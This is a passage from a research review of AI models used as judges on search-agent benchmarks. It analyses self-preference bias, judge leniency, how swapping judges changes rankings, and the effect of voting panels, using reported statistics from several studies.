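| Answers from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
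| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o was the strictest judge of every model's answers, including its own, but it rated its own answers more generously relative to Gemini's than Claude did. It put them 0.8 points behind Gemini's, while Claude put them 5.3 points behind. Comparing only the judges' scores for GPT-4o's answers would wrongly suggest that GPT-4o is biased against itself. Across the table, the judges accepted 82.9% of their own answers and 80.9% of the others'. Both averages weight each judge and each model equally, so differences in the judges' leniency and the answers' quality largely cancel, leaving a self-preference of about 2 points.

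This task was also hard for the judges. In a check against human labels, using the best prompt for each judge, they accepted between 32% and 56% of the answers that people had marked inaccurate. A judge that makes this many mistakes could be favouring its own answers in many of them.

### Self-recognition, familiar text and shared mistakes

One proposed cause is that models recognise their own writing. Ansari and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea on 200 of their questions by telling the judges which model wrote each answer. If knowing the author caused the bias, this should have increased it, but the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges may still recognise their own style when names are hidden, or may favour their own answers less when names are shown. In any case, hiding the names does little to prevent self-preference.

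There is better evidence that judges favor familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues found that tokens in same-family answers were, on average, about twice as probable as tokens in other families' answers. When they added this measure to a statistical model that already accounted for quality, style and length, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but stayed above zero.

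The researchers don't treat the 61% as the share of the bias that familiarity causes. A clear, correct answer may be both easier to predict and better. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experiment would have to change how predictable answers are without changing their quality. *Beyond the Surface* also identifies response style and the judge's later training data as factors, which is consistent with familiarity causing some of the bias but doesn't establish that it does.

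A third possible cause is that the judge and the answerer share mistakes. If a model has learned a wrong date, it may give that date in an answer and then accept it when judging. This could explain why Qwen2.5-72B so often chose its own wrong solutions to maths problems. Models from the same family may share training data, and so share some errors.

Giving the judge a reference answer should largely prevent it from favoring its own answers, except when it overrides the reference. Search agents may also be less affected by this bias, because many of their mistakes come from misreading a page the judge never sees rather than from faulty memory.

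Using the same model as agent and judge can also make grading more accurate, because both have learned the same facts. If the agent answers with a film's Japanese title, the same model acting as judge will probably match the title to the film, while a different model may fail to do so and reject a correct answer. The model would then accept more of its own answers than the other judge would, without being too lenient.

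### HyperBrowseComp's test of self-judging

Aji and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on search agents, because they had each model grade its own answers and then had three fixed judges regrade them with the same prompt. The regrading covered the eight combinations of model and search tool that had run completely, with 423 answers each (3,384 in total).

| Judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Agreement with self-judging | Accepted by self-judge, rejected by this judge | Rejected by self-judge, accepted by this judge |
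|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging | 723 | 21.37% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 740 | 21.87% | 99.32% | 3 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 706 | 20.86% | 98.85% | 28 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 696 | 20.57% | 98.79% | 34 | 7 |

Aji and colleagues conclude that self-judging introduces negligible bias. For the average score on this benchmark, that is fair.

The judges agreed on nearly all answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.96 for Kimi. Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement here because a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with self-judging 78.6% of the time.

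The disagreements are larger as a share of the accepted answers. Kimi rejected 34 (4.7%) of the 723 answers that the models had accepted when grading themselves, and GLM-4.7 rejected 28 (3.9%). Kimi accepted only 7 (0.3%) of the 2,661 answers that the models had rejected. At the same rates, on a benchmark where agents accept 80% of their own answers, their reported accuracy would be 3.7 points lower with Kimi as the judge than with self-judging.

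Random variation is unlikely to explain a split as uneven as 34 to 7. The split could reflect self-preference, but it could equally mean that Kimi grades all models' answers strictly. Self-preference would make a model more generous than Kimi by a larger margin on its own answers than on other models' answers. Aji and colleagues combine all eight runs in their table, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

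The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash are especially hard to interpret because it was already the self-judge in two of the eight runs. For those 846 of the 3,384 answers, the judge didn't change, so any flips were rerun noise. Nearly all of the 17 extra acceptances therefore probably came from the other six runs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and three GPT models had judged themselves. Those models accepted 495 of their own answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash would have accepted about 512, so they were, if anything, slightly stricter with their own answers than Gemini 3.7 Flash was.

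That is evidence against a large self-preference in those four models, but not in Gemini 3.7 Flash. Overall, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 34 more answers than GLM-4.7 and 44 more than Kimi. It favoured its family if most of those extra acceptances were for its own answers and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but was just lenient if they were spread evenly.

The combined table limits how much one family could have gained. Four of the runs used Gemini models and four used GPT models, with 1,692 answers on each side. By their own judgments, the Gemini models got 24.4% right and the GPT models 18.3%, a gap of 6.1 points. Kimi changed 41 verdicts. If all of these changes had helped the same family, the gap would have moved by 2.4 points, to 3.7 or 8.5. The true change was probably much smaller, but 2.4 points is not obviously negligible. The table also can't support the researchers' claim that rankings stay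 the same whichever judge is used, because it doesn't give a score for each run.

Aji and colleagues saved the verdicts, so they could answer most of these questions with a table that has one row per run and one column per judge. A person could also read the few dozen answers on which the judges disagreed and decide which verdicts were correct.

### A retail benchmark with a Qwen judge

In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for family preference more directly. Their agents search a simulated retailer's order tables, reviews and customer inquiries instead of the web. Most questions have a short answer, such as a name, a date or a total. Ten models, including Qwen3.6-Plus and two other Qwen models, answered 1,680 questions each. Qwen3.6-Plus then judged all 16,800 answers against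 reference answers.

Two judges from other families, Muse-Spark-1.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, then regraded all the answers. The researchers define bias as how much higher the Qwen judge scored Qwen models than each outside judge did.

| Outside judge | Extra score for all three Qwen models | Extra score for Qwen3.6-Plus alone |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | −0.1 points | +0.7 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | −0.8 points | −1.2 points |

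None of these figures was significantly above zero. Qwen3.6-Plus looks slightly generous to its own answers when compared with one judge and slightly harsh when compared with the other, so Choi and colleagues conclude that there is no detectable self-preference.

Differences in general leniency could explain the change of sign. Compared with three people who labelled 2,500 of the answers, Muse accepted about 3% fewer answers, Qwen about 1% more and MiMo about 5% more. So even without favouring its own answers, Qwen would look generous next to Muse and harsh next to MiMo. The stated definition of bias includes no correction for this difference, but correcting for it probably wouldn't reveal a hidden preference, because the extra credit Qwen gives itself relative to Muse is smaller than its greater leniency would produce.

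Qwen made few errors when checked against human labels, which left little room for generous grading. Only 2.9% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it rejected 1.6% of the right ones. On 10,890 answers that a program could also grade with fixed rules, the program reported an accuracy of 46.8% and Qwen 47.3%. When the researchers ran the Qwen judge three times, 98.4% of its verdicts were the same in every run.

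This is stronger evidence than the *HyperBrowseComp* test because it separates the judge's family from the others and includes human labels. But it covers only one judge. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol was nine times as biased as Qwen 3.8 27B, so a result for Qwen may not apply to GPT.

### Does the reference answer make the difference?

The studies that found a clear preference are also the ones in which the judge had no short reference answer.

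| Study | What the judge had to compare with | Judge's task | Preference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aji and colleagues | Short reference answer | Correct or incorrect | Average score 0.5 points lower to 0.8 higher than with other judges |
| Choi and colleagues | Short reference answer, for most questions | Correct or incorrect | −1.2 to +0.7 points for itself, not significant |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Long source document | Are all claims supported? | +3.23% on average for itself |
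| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | No reference answer | Score on several qualities | About 0.02 for some models, none or negative for others |
| Awuni and colleagues | No reference answer | Pick the better of two | +3.4 to +8.4 points for its family |
| Ansari and colleagues | No reference answer | Rank eight answers | 1.22 places higher for itself |

The pattern fits, but the studies also differ in their models, questions, answer lengths and units. A rise of 1.22 places in a ranking doesn't convert into points of accuracy, because an answer can move up a ranking without any judge changing its verdict on whether the answer is correct.

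A fairer test would give the same judges the same answers with and without a reference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) did this for image captions. Models that can read images scored their own captions and those written by others, and favoured their own. Providing reference captions changed the size of this preference in most cases but didn't remove it. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other's captions.

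A reference caption leaves much more to the judge's discretion than a reference answer to a BrowseComp question does. Many different captions can describe a photo well, so the judge still has to decide which is better. Each BrowseComp question has one short answer, which is probably what protects the score, and the reference helps by giving the judge that answer.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a judge can favour itself only on doubtful answers, and these make up 8% of the total, as in the study of Humanity's Last Exam. If the judge accepts 6.7 points more of its own doubtful answers than of other models', which is the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, its reported accuracy rises by:

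0.08 × 6.7 = about 0.5 points

Even a preference of 20 points on doubtful answers would add only 1.6 points. The figure of 6.7 comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration, but it means that judges could be as biased on doubtful short answers as on essays without the bias showing up in either reference-based study. In the retail study, half a point for Qwen3.6-Plus would be about 8 of its 1,680 answers.

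If 40% of the answers were doubtful, the same 6.7-point preference would add 2.7 points, close to what Jacovi and colleagues found for long answers.

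## Does the judge decide which system comes out ahead?

The judge usually doesn't change which system comes out ahead, if the same judge grades both systems and the lead is more than a few points. Smaller leads are less reliable. Comparisons between papers are also less reliable, because researchers often use different judges even when they use the same questions.

### The judges behind published scores

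Published scores on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, come from at least three different judges. Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark, used GPT-4.1 as the judge for their main results. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested six models on the same 830 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to compress their own search history and used Qwen3-32B as the judge.

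| Study | Questions | Judge | Relation to the systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, 830 | GPT-4.1, with Qwen3-32B as a check | Both are among the models tested |
| Liu and Zhu | BrowseComp-Plus, 830 | GPT-4o | Same developer as one of the six models |
| Wu and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, 830 | Qwen3-32B | Same family as every model tested |
| *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* | BrowseComp, 60 | GPT-4o | Outside judge for the Anthropic and Google products |
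| Aji and colleagues | HyperBrowseComp, 423 | Each model under test | Self-judging |
| Wang and colleagues | EvoBrowseComp, 800 | GLM-5 without reasoning | One of the 12 models tested |

Wu and colleagues justify their choice by stating that Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 disagree on less than 1% of answers. That can't be true of every agent. Chen and colleagues found that these two judges' scores for o3 differed by 2.41 points, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 2.41% of its answers. Wu and colleagues' figure may be about right for the agents they trained, because the best of them scored only 14.7%. In Chen and colleagues' study, switching between these judges changed the weakest agents' scores by only 0.18 points on average.

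Using a Qwen judge also does little to distort comparisons within that paper. Every agent in it runs on a Qwen model, so if the judge favored its own model family, all their scores would rise. That bias would matter more if a reader compared those scores with a GPT model's score from another paper.

### Comparing scores from different papers

When one judge grades two systems, much of its leniency cancels out of the gap between them. This doesn't happen when each system has its own judge. Suppose judge 1 graded system X in one paper and judge 2 graded system Y in another. The lead that a reader sees is:

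reported lead of X = lead of X under judge 1 − points that Y would gain by moving from judge 1 to judge 2

The last term is the full effect of swapping judges. Two of the ten judges would give scores 6.4 points apart on the Humanity's Last Exam answers discussed earlier. If two papers had each graded a different system with one of those judges, a 5-point lead could come entirely from the judges.

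Wang and colleagues, for example, used GLM-5 to grade three models on their own questions. They then compared the results with scores copied from three developers' reports for BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH.

| Questions | Source of the scores | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Developers' reports | 69.0% | 62.0% | 51.4% |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | GLM-5 as judge | 42.0% | 39.2% | 23.0% |
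| BrowseComp-ZH | Developers' reports | 70.3% | 72.7% | 65.0% |
| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | GLM-5 as judge | 34.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their questions are harder. The scores are 23 to 42 points lower, which is too much for a change of judge to explain, but other differences in the setup could explain part of the gap. For example, they allowed each agent 40 tool calls per question. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its maximum reasoning effort and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at a lower effort setting.

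The order of the models is harder to interpret. GLM-5 leads Qwen3.5 by 2.4 points on BrowseComp-ZH, but trails it by 4 points on the new Chinese questions. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions, so the 2.4-point lead is only 7 answers. The reversal could come from the questions, the agents' settings or the graders, and the table doesn't list the graders used for the copied scores.

Self-preference probably doesn't explain Qwen3.5's lead on the new questions, because GLM-5 was the judge. If GLM-5 favored its own answers, Qwen3.5's true lead would be larger. But a small self-preference could explain why GLM-5 ties with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 30.5%.

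Even if every paper used the same judge, their scores might not be comparable. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) compared a system that plans its research in small steps with simpler agents on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. One of the simpler agents, a version of Qwen3-235B running in a standard loop of reasoning and searching, scored 52.0%. Wu and colleagues also ran a version of Qwen3-235B in this kind of loop, and it scored 13.6%.

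The smaller set has a larger share of easy questions, which explains some of the difference. But even on the questions each paper classifies as easy, the scores were 90% and 38%. The papers also used different context limits, and perhaps different search tools. Changing the judge would probably explain very little of a gap this large.

### Two tests in which the order mostly held

Pauli, Panda and colleagues (2026) checked whether a large lead on *FORCE-Bench*, their benchmark for agents doing finance work, could be due to the judge. For 100 questions about customers' and suppliers' accounts, GPT-5.2 compared the facts in each response with the company's records and gave an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's own Finance Agent averaged 0.77 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.41.

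Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded Haiku's saved responses and scored their accuracy 0.037 higher on average, which would bring Haiku to about 0.45. Opus did not regrade the Finance Agent's responses, so we don't know exactly how the gap would change. But the lead would disappear only if Opus scored the Finance Agent about 0.32 lower than GPT-5.2 did, which is very unlikely.

The two judges' accuracy scores for Haiku's responses had a rank correlation of 0.944, so the judges mostly agreed on which of those responses were more accurate. Pauli and colleagues treat their analysis as evidence that the ranking of systems doesn't depend on the judge, but this correlation doesn't compare Haiku with other systems. The better evidence for the ranking is that the lead is about ten times the difference between the judges.

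On clarity, which the judges had no records to check against, GPT-5.2 scored Haiku's responses 0.10 to 0.13 lower than Opus did. That gap is about three times the gap on accuracy, and larger than the Finance Agent's 0.09 clarity lead over GPT-5.5. If different judges had graded those two systems, their order could easily have reversed.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) regraded several systems instead of one. Seven models did research tasks, such as repairing a training program, and a judge, usually GLM-5.3, checked the results against a list of yes-or-no requirements. On 20 of the 75 tasks, the researchers compared GLM-5.3's rankings of the models with those from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash.

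The DeepSeek and Qwen judges agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts. In 648 of their 715 disagreements, Qwen marked the requirement as passed and DeepSeek marked it as failed. Overall, Qwen marked 88.0% of the requirements as passed, and DeepSeek marked 82.1% as passed.

Despite this 5.9-point difference, the models' order barely changed. The researchers ranked the models by the average share of requirements they met, and any two judges' rankings had a correlation of either 0.964 or 0.929. With seven models and no ties, 0.964 means that one pair of adjacent models swapped places, and 0.929 means that two pairs did. GPT-6.1-Sol came first with all three judges, none of which is an OpenAI model.

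Most of Qwen's leniency as a judge cancelled out when models were compared, because it applied to every model. Some models next to each other in the ranking were also nearly tied. Across all 75 tasks, for example, Qwen3.8-Max met 85.45% of the requirements and Kimi-K3 met 85.33%.

The order was slightly less stable when a model had to meet every requirement to get credit for a task. The average correlation was then 0.90, compared with 0.95 when models were scored by the share of requirements they met. This is probably because one changed verdict can turn a successful task into a failure.

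These results would be less reassuring if the scores came from separate papers with different judges, because the 5.9-point difference between the DeepSeek and Qwen judges is larger than the 3.5-point gap between first and third place. The test also used only 20 tasks, and all three judges are related to at least one of the models they graded.

### Replacing string matching with a judge

Rankings can change much more when researchers change the type of grader. Pall's *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave 12 models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Each question came with the relevant passage, so the models didn't need to search. Pall scored the answers with string-matching rules, then had phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to the 12 being tested, judge the same answers. String matching decided the 62 yes-or-no questions both times.

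| Model | String matching | Rank | Judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 1 | 89.7% | 9 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 3 | 88.6% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 10 | 94.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 12 | 92.4% | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fell eight places in the ranking without losing a point, because other models' scores rose. The correlation between the two methods' rankings was −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with only 12 models.

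The cause of the reordering is unclear. One possible explanation is that string matching rejects long answers that include reasoning steps, but Pall found that answer length didn't predict whether the judge would overturn a rejection, after accounting for model and question type.

The judge's ranking may be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged 874 answers that string matching had rejected, and agreed with phi4-mini on 79.9% of them. Pall then graded 174 of the answers the two judges disagreed on, and agreed with Gemini on 56.9% and phi4-mini on 43.1%. All 12 models scored within 7.6 points of each other with phi4-mini as the judge, so a different judge could plausibly produce another order.

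Combining string matching with the judge gave a third ranking. When an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill rose from last place to a tie for first, at 98.0%. Cao and colleagues also use a rule like this, which can correct string matching's wrong rejections but not its wrong acceptances.

### Preference rankings can change a lot

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied judges that had no reference answer. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see responses from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. Five judges from three companies each compared the same pairs of responses in both orders. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses before collecting the judges' verdicts, though they later dropped a sixth judge.

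The paper ranks nine systems by the human votes and by each judge's verdicts, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so we can calculate from tau how many each judge reversed.

| Judge | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
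|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.667.

Collecting more verdicts would not solve the problem. The human votes gave a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked that winner for 22 of the pairs after only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna did not reliably pick it for 16 of them, even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts.

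Agreement between two judges was also hard to interpret. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs and matched the human votes on 22, so they shared their one error. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion on only eight pairs, seven of which matched the human votes. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left no conclusion for the other 15 pairs. Without the human votes, researchers wouldn't know which of the two was less reliable.

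These results concern preferences, so they don't show that rankings on BrowseComp would change this much. Each comparison has only one person's vote, and that person may have preferred the worse response. Opus may therefore be a better judge of quality than its score suggests.

### How large a lead is large enough?

If the same judge grades both systems, a judge swap changes the lead only when it moves their scores by different amounts:

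new lead = old lead + change in the leader's score − change in the rival's score

When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the largest rise and the largest fall in a score added up to 2.53 points, so every system that had led another by more than that stayed ahead of it.

This suggests a working rule for BrowseComp-style questions. If one capable judge grades both systems on the same questions, a lead of 5 points or more will probably hold under another capable judge. A 3-point lead would have held in this particular swap, but another pair of judges could differ more. A lead under about 2.5 points needs a direct test. If the two scores come from different papers, even a 5-point lead may mean little.

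The agreement rate gives a stricter test. If two judges disagree on 1.2% of each system's answers, switching judges can shrink the lead by at most 2.4 percentage points. The lead shrinks that much only if every disagreement lowers the leader's score or raises its rival's.

In the study by Liu and Zhu, GLM 5.1 scored 74.1%, Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 68.6%. GLM leads Kimi by 4.9 points and would probably still lead under a different judge. Kimi leads DeepSeek by 0.6 points, or five answers, and a slightly more lenient judge could eliminate that lead.

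One reason is that Kimi gave no final answer to 16.5% of the questions, compared with 0.7% for DeepSeek. A judge can't wrongly accept a missing answer, so Kimi had about 119 wrong answers that a lenient judge might accept, while DeepSeek had about 255. If another judge accepted an extra 4% of these wrong answers from each system, DeepSeek would gain about ten accepted answers and Kimi about five.

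### Comparing small leads question by question

Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't add to either system's lead. In Pall's study, string matching gave all 12 models the same result on 148 of the 406 questions, so those questions couldn't separate the models. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong.

With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, *DAGent* scored 47.3% on 150 questions and its strongest competitor scored 43.3%, a difference of six answers. How easily chance could produce this difference depends on how many questions only one of the two systems solved. If *DAGent* alone solved six questions and the competitor alone solved none, a split this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time between equally good systems. If *DAGent* alone solved 16 and the competitor alone solved 10, the total scores would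 be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

In Liu and colleagues' other tests, *DAGent* also led by eight answers with a smaller Qwen model and by eight with a larger one, which makes a lucky result less likely. But a judge biased toward the way *DAGent* writes its answers could favor it in all three tests.

Pall ran paired comparisons on all 66 pairs of models, using the string-matching scores. The difference was significant at the 5% level for 36 pairs, but for only 15 or 16 after a correction for the number of tests. Some questions came from the same document, so their results were not fully independent. When Pall grouped related documents in the analysis, 29 pairs were significant before the correction and 11 after it.

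Researchers can check whether a small lead depends on the judge by having a second judge regrade both systems' saved answers and then repeating the paired comparison. Suppose that under the first judge, only system X is correct on 60 questions and only system Y is correct on 55. If those counts are 56 and 58 under the second judge, the winner depends on the judge, and a person can read the answers whose verdicts changed.

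The second judge has to grade every answer, including those to questions on which the systems tied under the first judge. If the first judge accepted both systems' answers and the second rejects one, that question now affects the lead.

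## Which practices reduce judge bias?

No single practice removes every kind of judge error. An outside judge can't favour its own answers but may still be too lenient, and a panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members share. Researchers need to compare their judges' grades with human grades on some of the answers to find out which errors the judges make and which practice is worth using.

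### One outside judge for every system

If one outside judge grades every system, no model grades itself, and most of the judge's leniency cancels out when readers compare two scores. This costs nothing extra, because some model has to grade the answers anyway. The judge should come from a different model family than the systems it grades, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that some judges favour other models from their own family as well as themselves.

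An older study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), suggests that models can favor their own answers even when they grade against a reference answer. It had models grade their own and each other's answers to multi-step questions and compared the scores with human ones. On one question set, Bamboogle, each model got its most generous score from itself, which differences in the judges' overall leniency can't explain alone. The two recent tests on short answers found no clear effect, so newer models may be better at following the reference.

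Switching to another developer's judge would probably not remove a preference that many judges share. A different paper titled *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik, tested five judges from four developers on preference judgments. Most of them favoured answers with markdown formatting over plain prose, and this bias was far larger than any effect of the answers' order. Formatting has less scope to affect the grade when the judge checks against a short reference answer, but a BrowseComp judge still receives the whole formatted response.

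### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers, each with a reference answer and grades from three experts. It first kept the 36 judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Because a judge can correlate highly with experts and still be too lenient or too strict, it also calculated Cohen's kappa. By that measure, 27 of the 36 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better.

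A newer or larger model was not always a better judge. Llama-3-70B had the highest correlation, at 0.880, while GPT-5-chat ranked 33rd, at 0.809. The top judge in the kappa test, Mixtral-8x22B, had also written some of the answers, and Llama models or models built on them had written the rest. These results may not carry over to a benchmark that compares GPT and Claude agents.

Researchers should check the judge's agreement with human graders separately for each system they compare. Suppose a judge grades 200 answers from each of five systems and agrees with people on 97% of the 1,000. If its 30 errors include three wrong acceptances and three wrong rejections for each system, every score is right. If 20 of the errors are wrong acceptances for one system and the other 10 are on other systems, the first system's score is 10 points too high. The overall agreement is 97% in both cases. Checking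 each system is expensive because five systems need about five times as many human labels as one.

Overall agreement can also favour a judge that accepts nearly everything. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared possible judges on 320 long answers that should rely only on a given document. Its published rates imply that people marked 252 answers accurate and 68 inaccurate.

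| Judge and prompt | Agreement with people | Inaccurate answers accepted | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 58 of 68 | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.9% | 35 of 68 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.6% | 22 of 68 | 64.1% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often, but it identified only 10 of the 68 inaccurate answers. Cheng and colleagues instead chose the other two judges, using a measure that weights accurate and inaccurate answers equally.

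The prompt needs testing along with the judge. In the study by Verga and colleagues, GPT-4's kappa with human graders on one set of questions was 0.518 without examples in the prompt, 0.627 with them, and 0.725 when the prompt also told GPT-4 not to overthink. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had been relying on outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge.

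Small sets of human labels are useful mainly for finding large problems with a judge. Google's *Build an expert judge*, on Chrome for Developers, suggests that experts label 30 to 50 samples and that a second expert check some of them. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on the same site, gives an example with 10 passes and 20 failures, some obvious and some subtle. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers would still have a 36% chance of rejecting all 20 failures.

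### Majority vote, average or lowest verdict

A panel can combine its verdicts in several ways. Under a majority vote, an answer counts as correct if most judges accept it. Averaging gives an answer partial credit, such as two thirds of a point if two of three judges accept it. If the panel takes the lowest verdict, an answer counts as correct only if every judge accepts it.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are right, and each of three judges misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. A single judge then accepts 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so the reported accuracy is 32% instead of 30%.

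If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote fails only when at least two judges make a mistake on the same answer:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = about 0.7%

The panel then reports 30.3%. But some answers are hard for every judge. Suppose all three judges misgrade the same 2% of answers, and each independently misgrades about 3.1% of the rest. Each judge's error rate is still 5%, but the majority is now wrong on 2.3% of answers, and the panel reports 30.9%.

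| Judges' errors | Average | Majority vote | Lowest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32.0% | 30.3% | 25.7% |
| Partly shared | 32.0% | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| Identical | 32.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

Averaging doesn't help in this example because all three judges have the same bias. It would help if one judge were too lenient and another too strict. Taking the lowest verdict removes most wrong acceptances when errors are independent, but it also rejects any correct answer that even one judge rejects.

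A majority vote can also be worse than the best judge on the panel. If three judges make errors independently, at rates of 2%, 15% and 15%, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of answers, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the better one.

Panels also reduce self-preference but don't remove it. Suppose outside judges each accept half of a system's doubtful answers, but the system's own model accepts 70%. If that model is one of three judges on a panel and the judges decide independently, the majority accepts 60%, compared with 50% for a system without its own model on the panel. The system's advantage on these answers is then 10 points, rather than the 20 it would have if its own model were the only judge.

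### How panels have performed

Verga and colleagues proposed panels of smaller models as a cheaper and less biased replacement for GPT-4, which was the usual judge at the time. Their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 decided by majority vote whether answers matched the references. It cost about one-eighth to one-seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo because all three models were small.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
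|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Measured by kappa, the panel agreed with human graders clearly more than GPT-4 did. It agreed with them only slightly more than its own best member did on two question sets, and slightly less on the third. Its main advantage was that researchers didn't have to know in advance which member would be best. Its errors also varied less across the systems it graded. On multi-step HotpotQA questions, the gap between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

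FaithJudge, a method for detecting claims that a source document doesn't support, gave mixed results in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The method first gives the judge other responses to the same document, with human notes on their errors. On one set of summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported responses) of 84.0%, compared with 80.2% for a majority vote of o3-mini and three weaker judges.

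A second test combined o3-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, whose accuracy was closer to o3-mini's. The panel's vote was more accurate than each individual judge on three of four tasks, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. On the fourth, question answering, it scored 83.8%, below o3-mini's 85.4%. Tamber and colleagues kept o3-mini as the only judge to save money.

Shared errors limit what larger panels can achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as:

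effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)·*φ*)

A panel of nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them. These questions are often ambiguous, and single judges were wrong about 30% of the time, so panels are probably more accurate when they grade short answers against a reference. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in preference judging, where ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes. Using different model families,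 prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops near-duplicate judges from dominating the vote, but it can't correct an error that every judge makes. Two other weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

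### Matching the voting rule to the judges' errors

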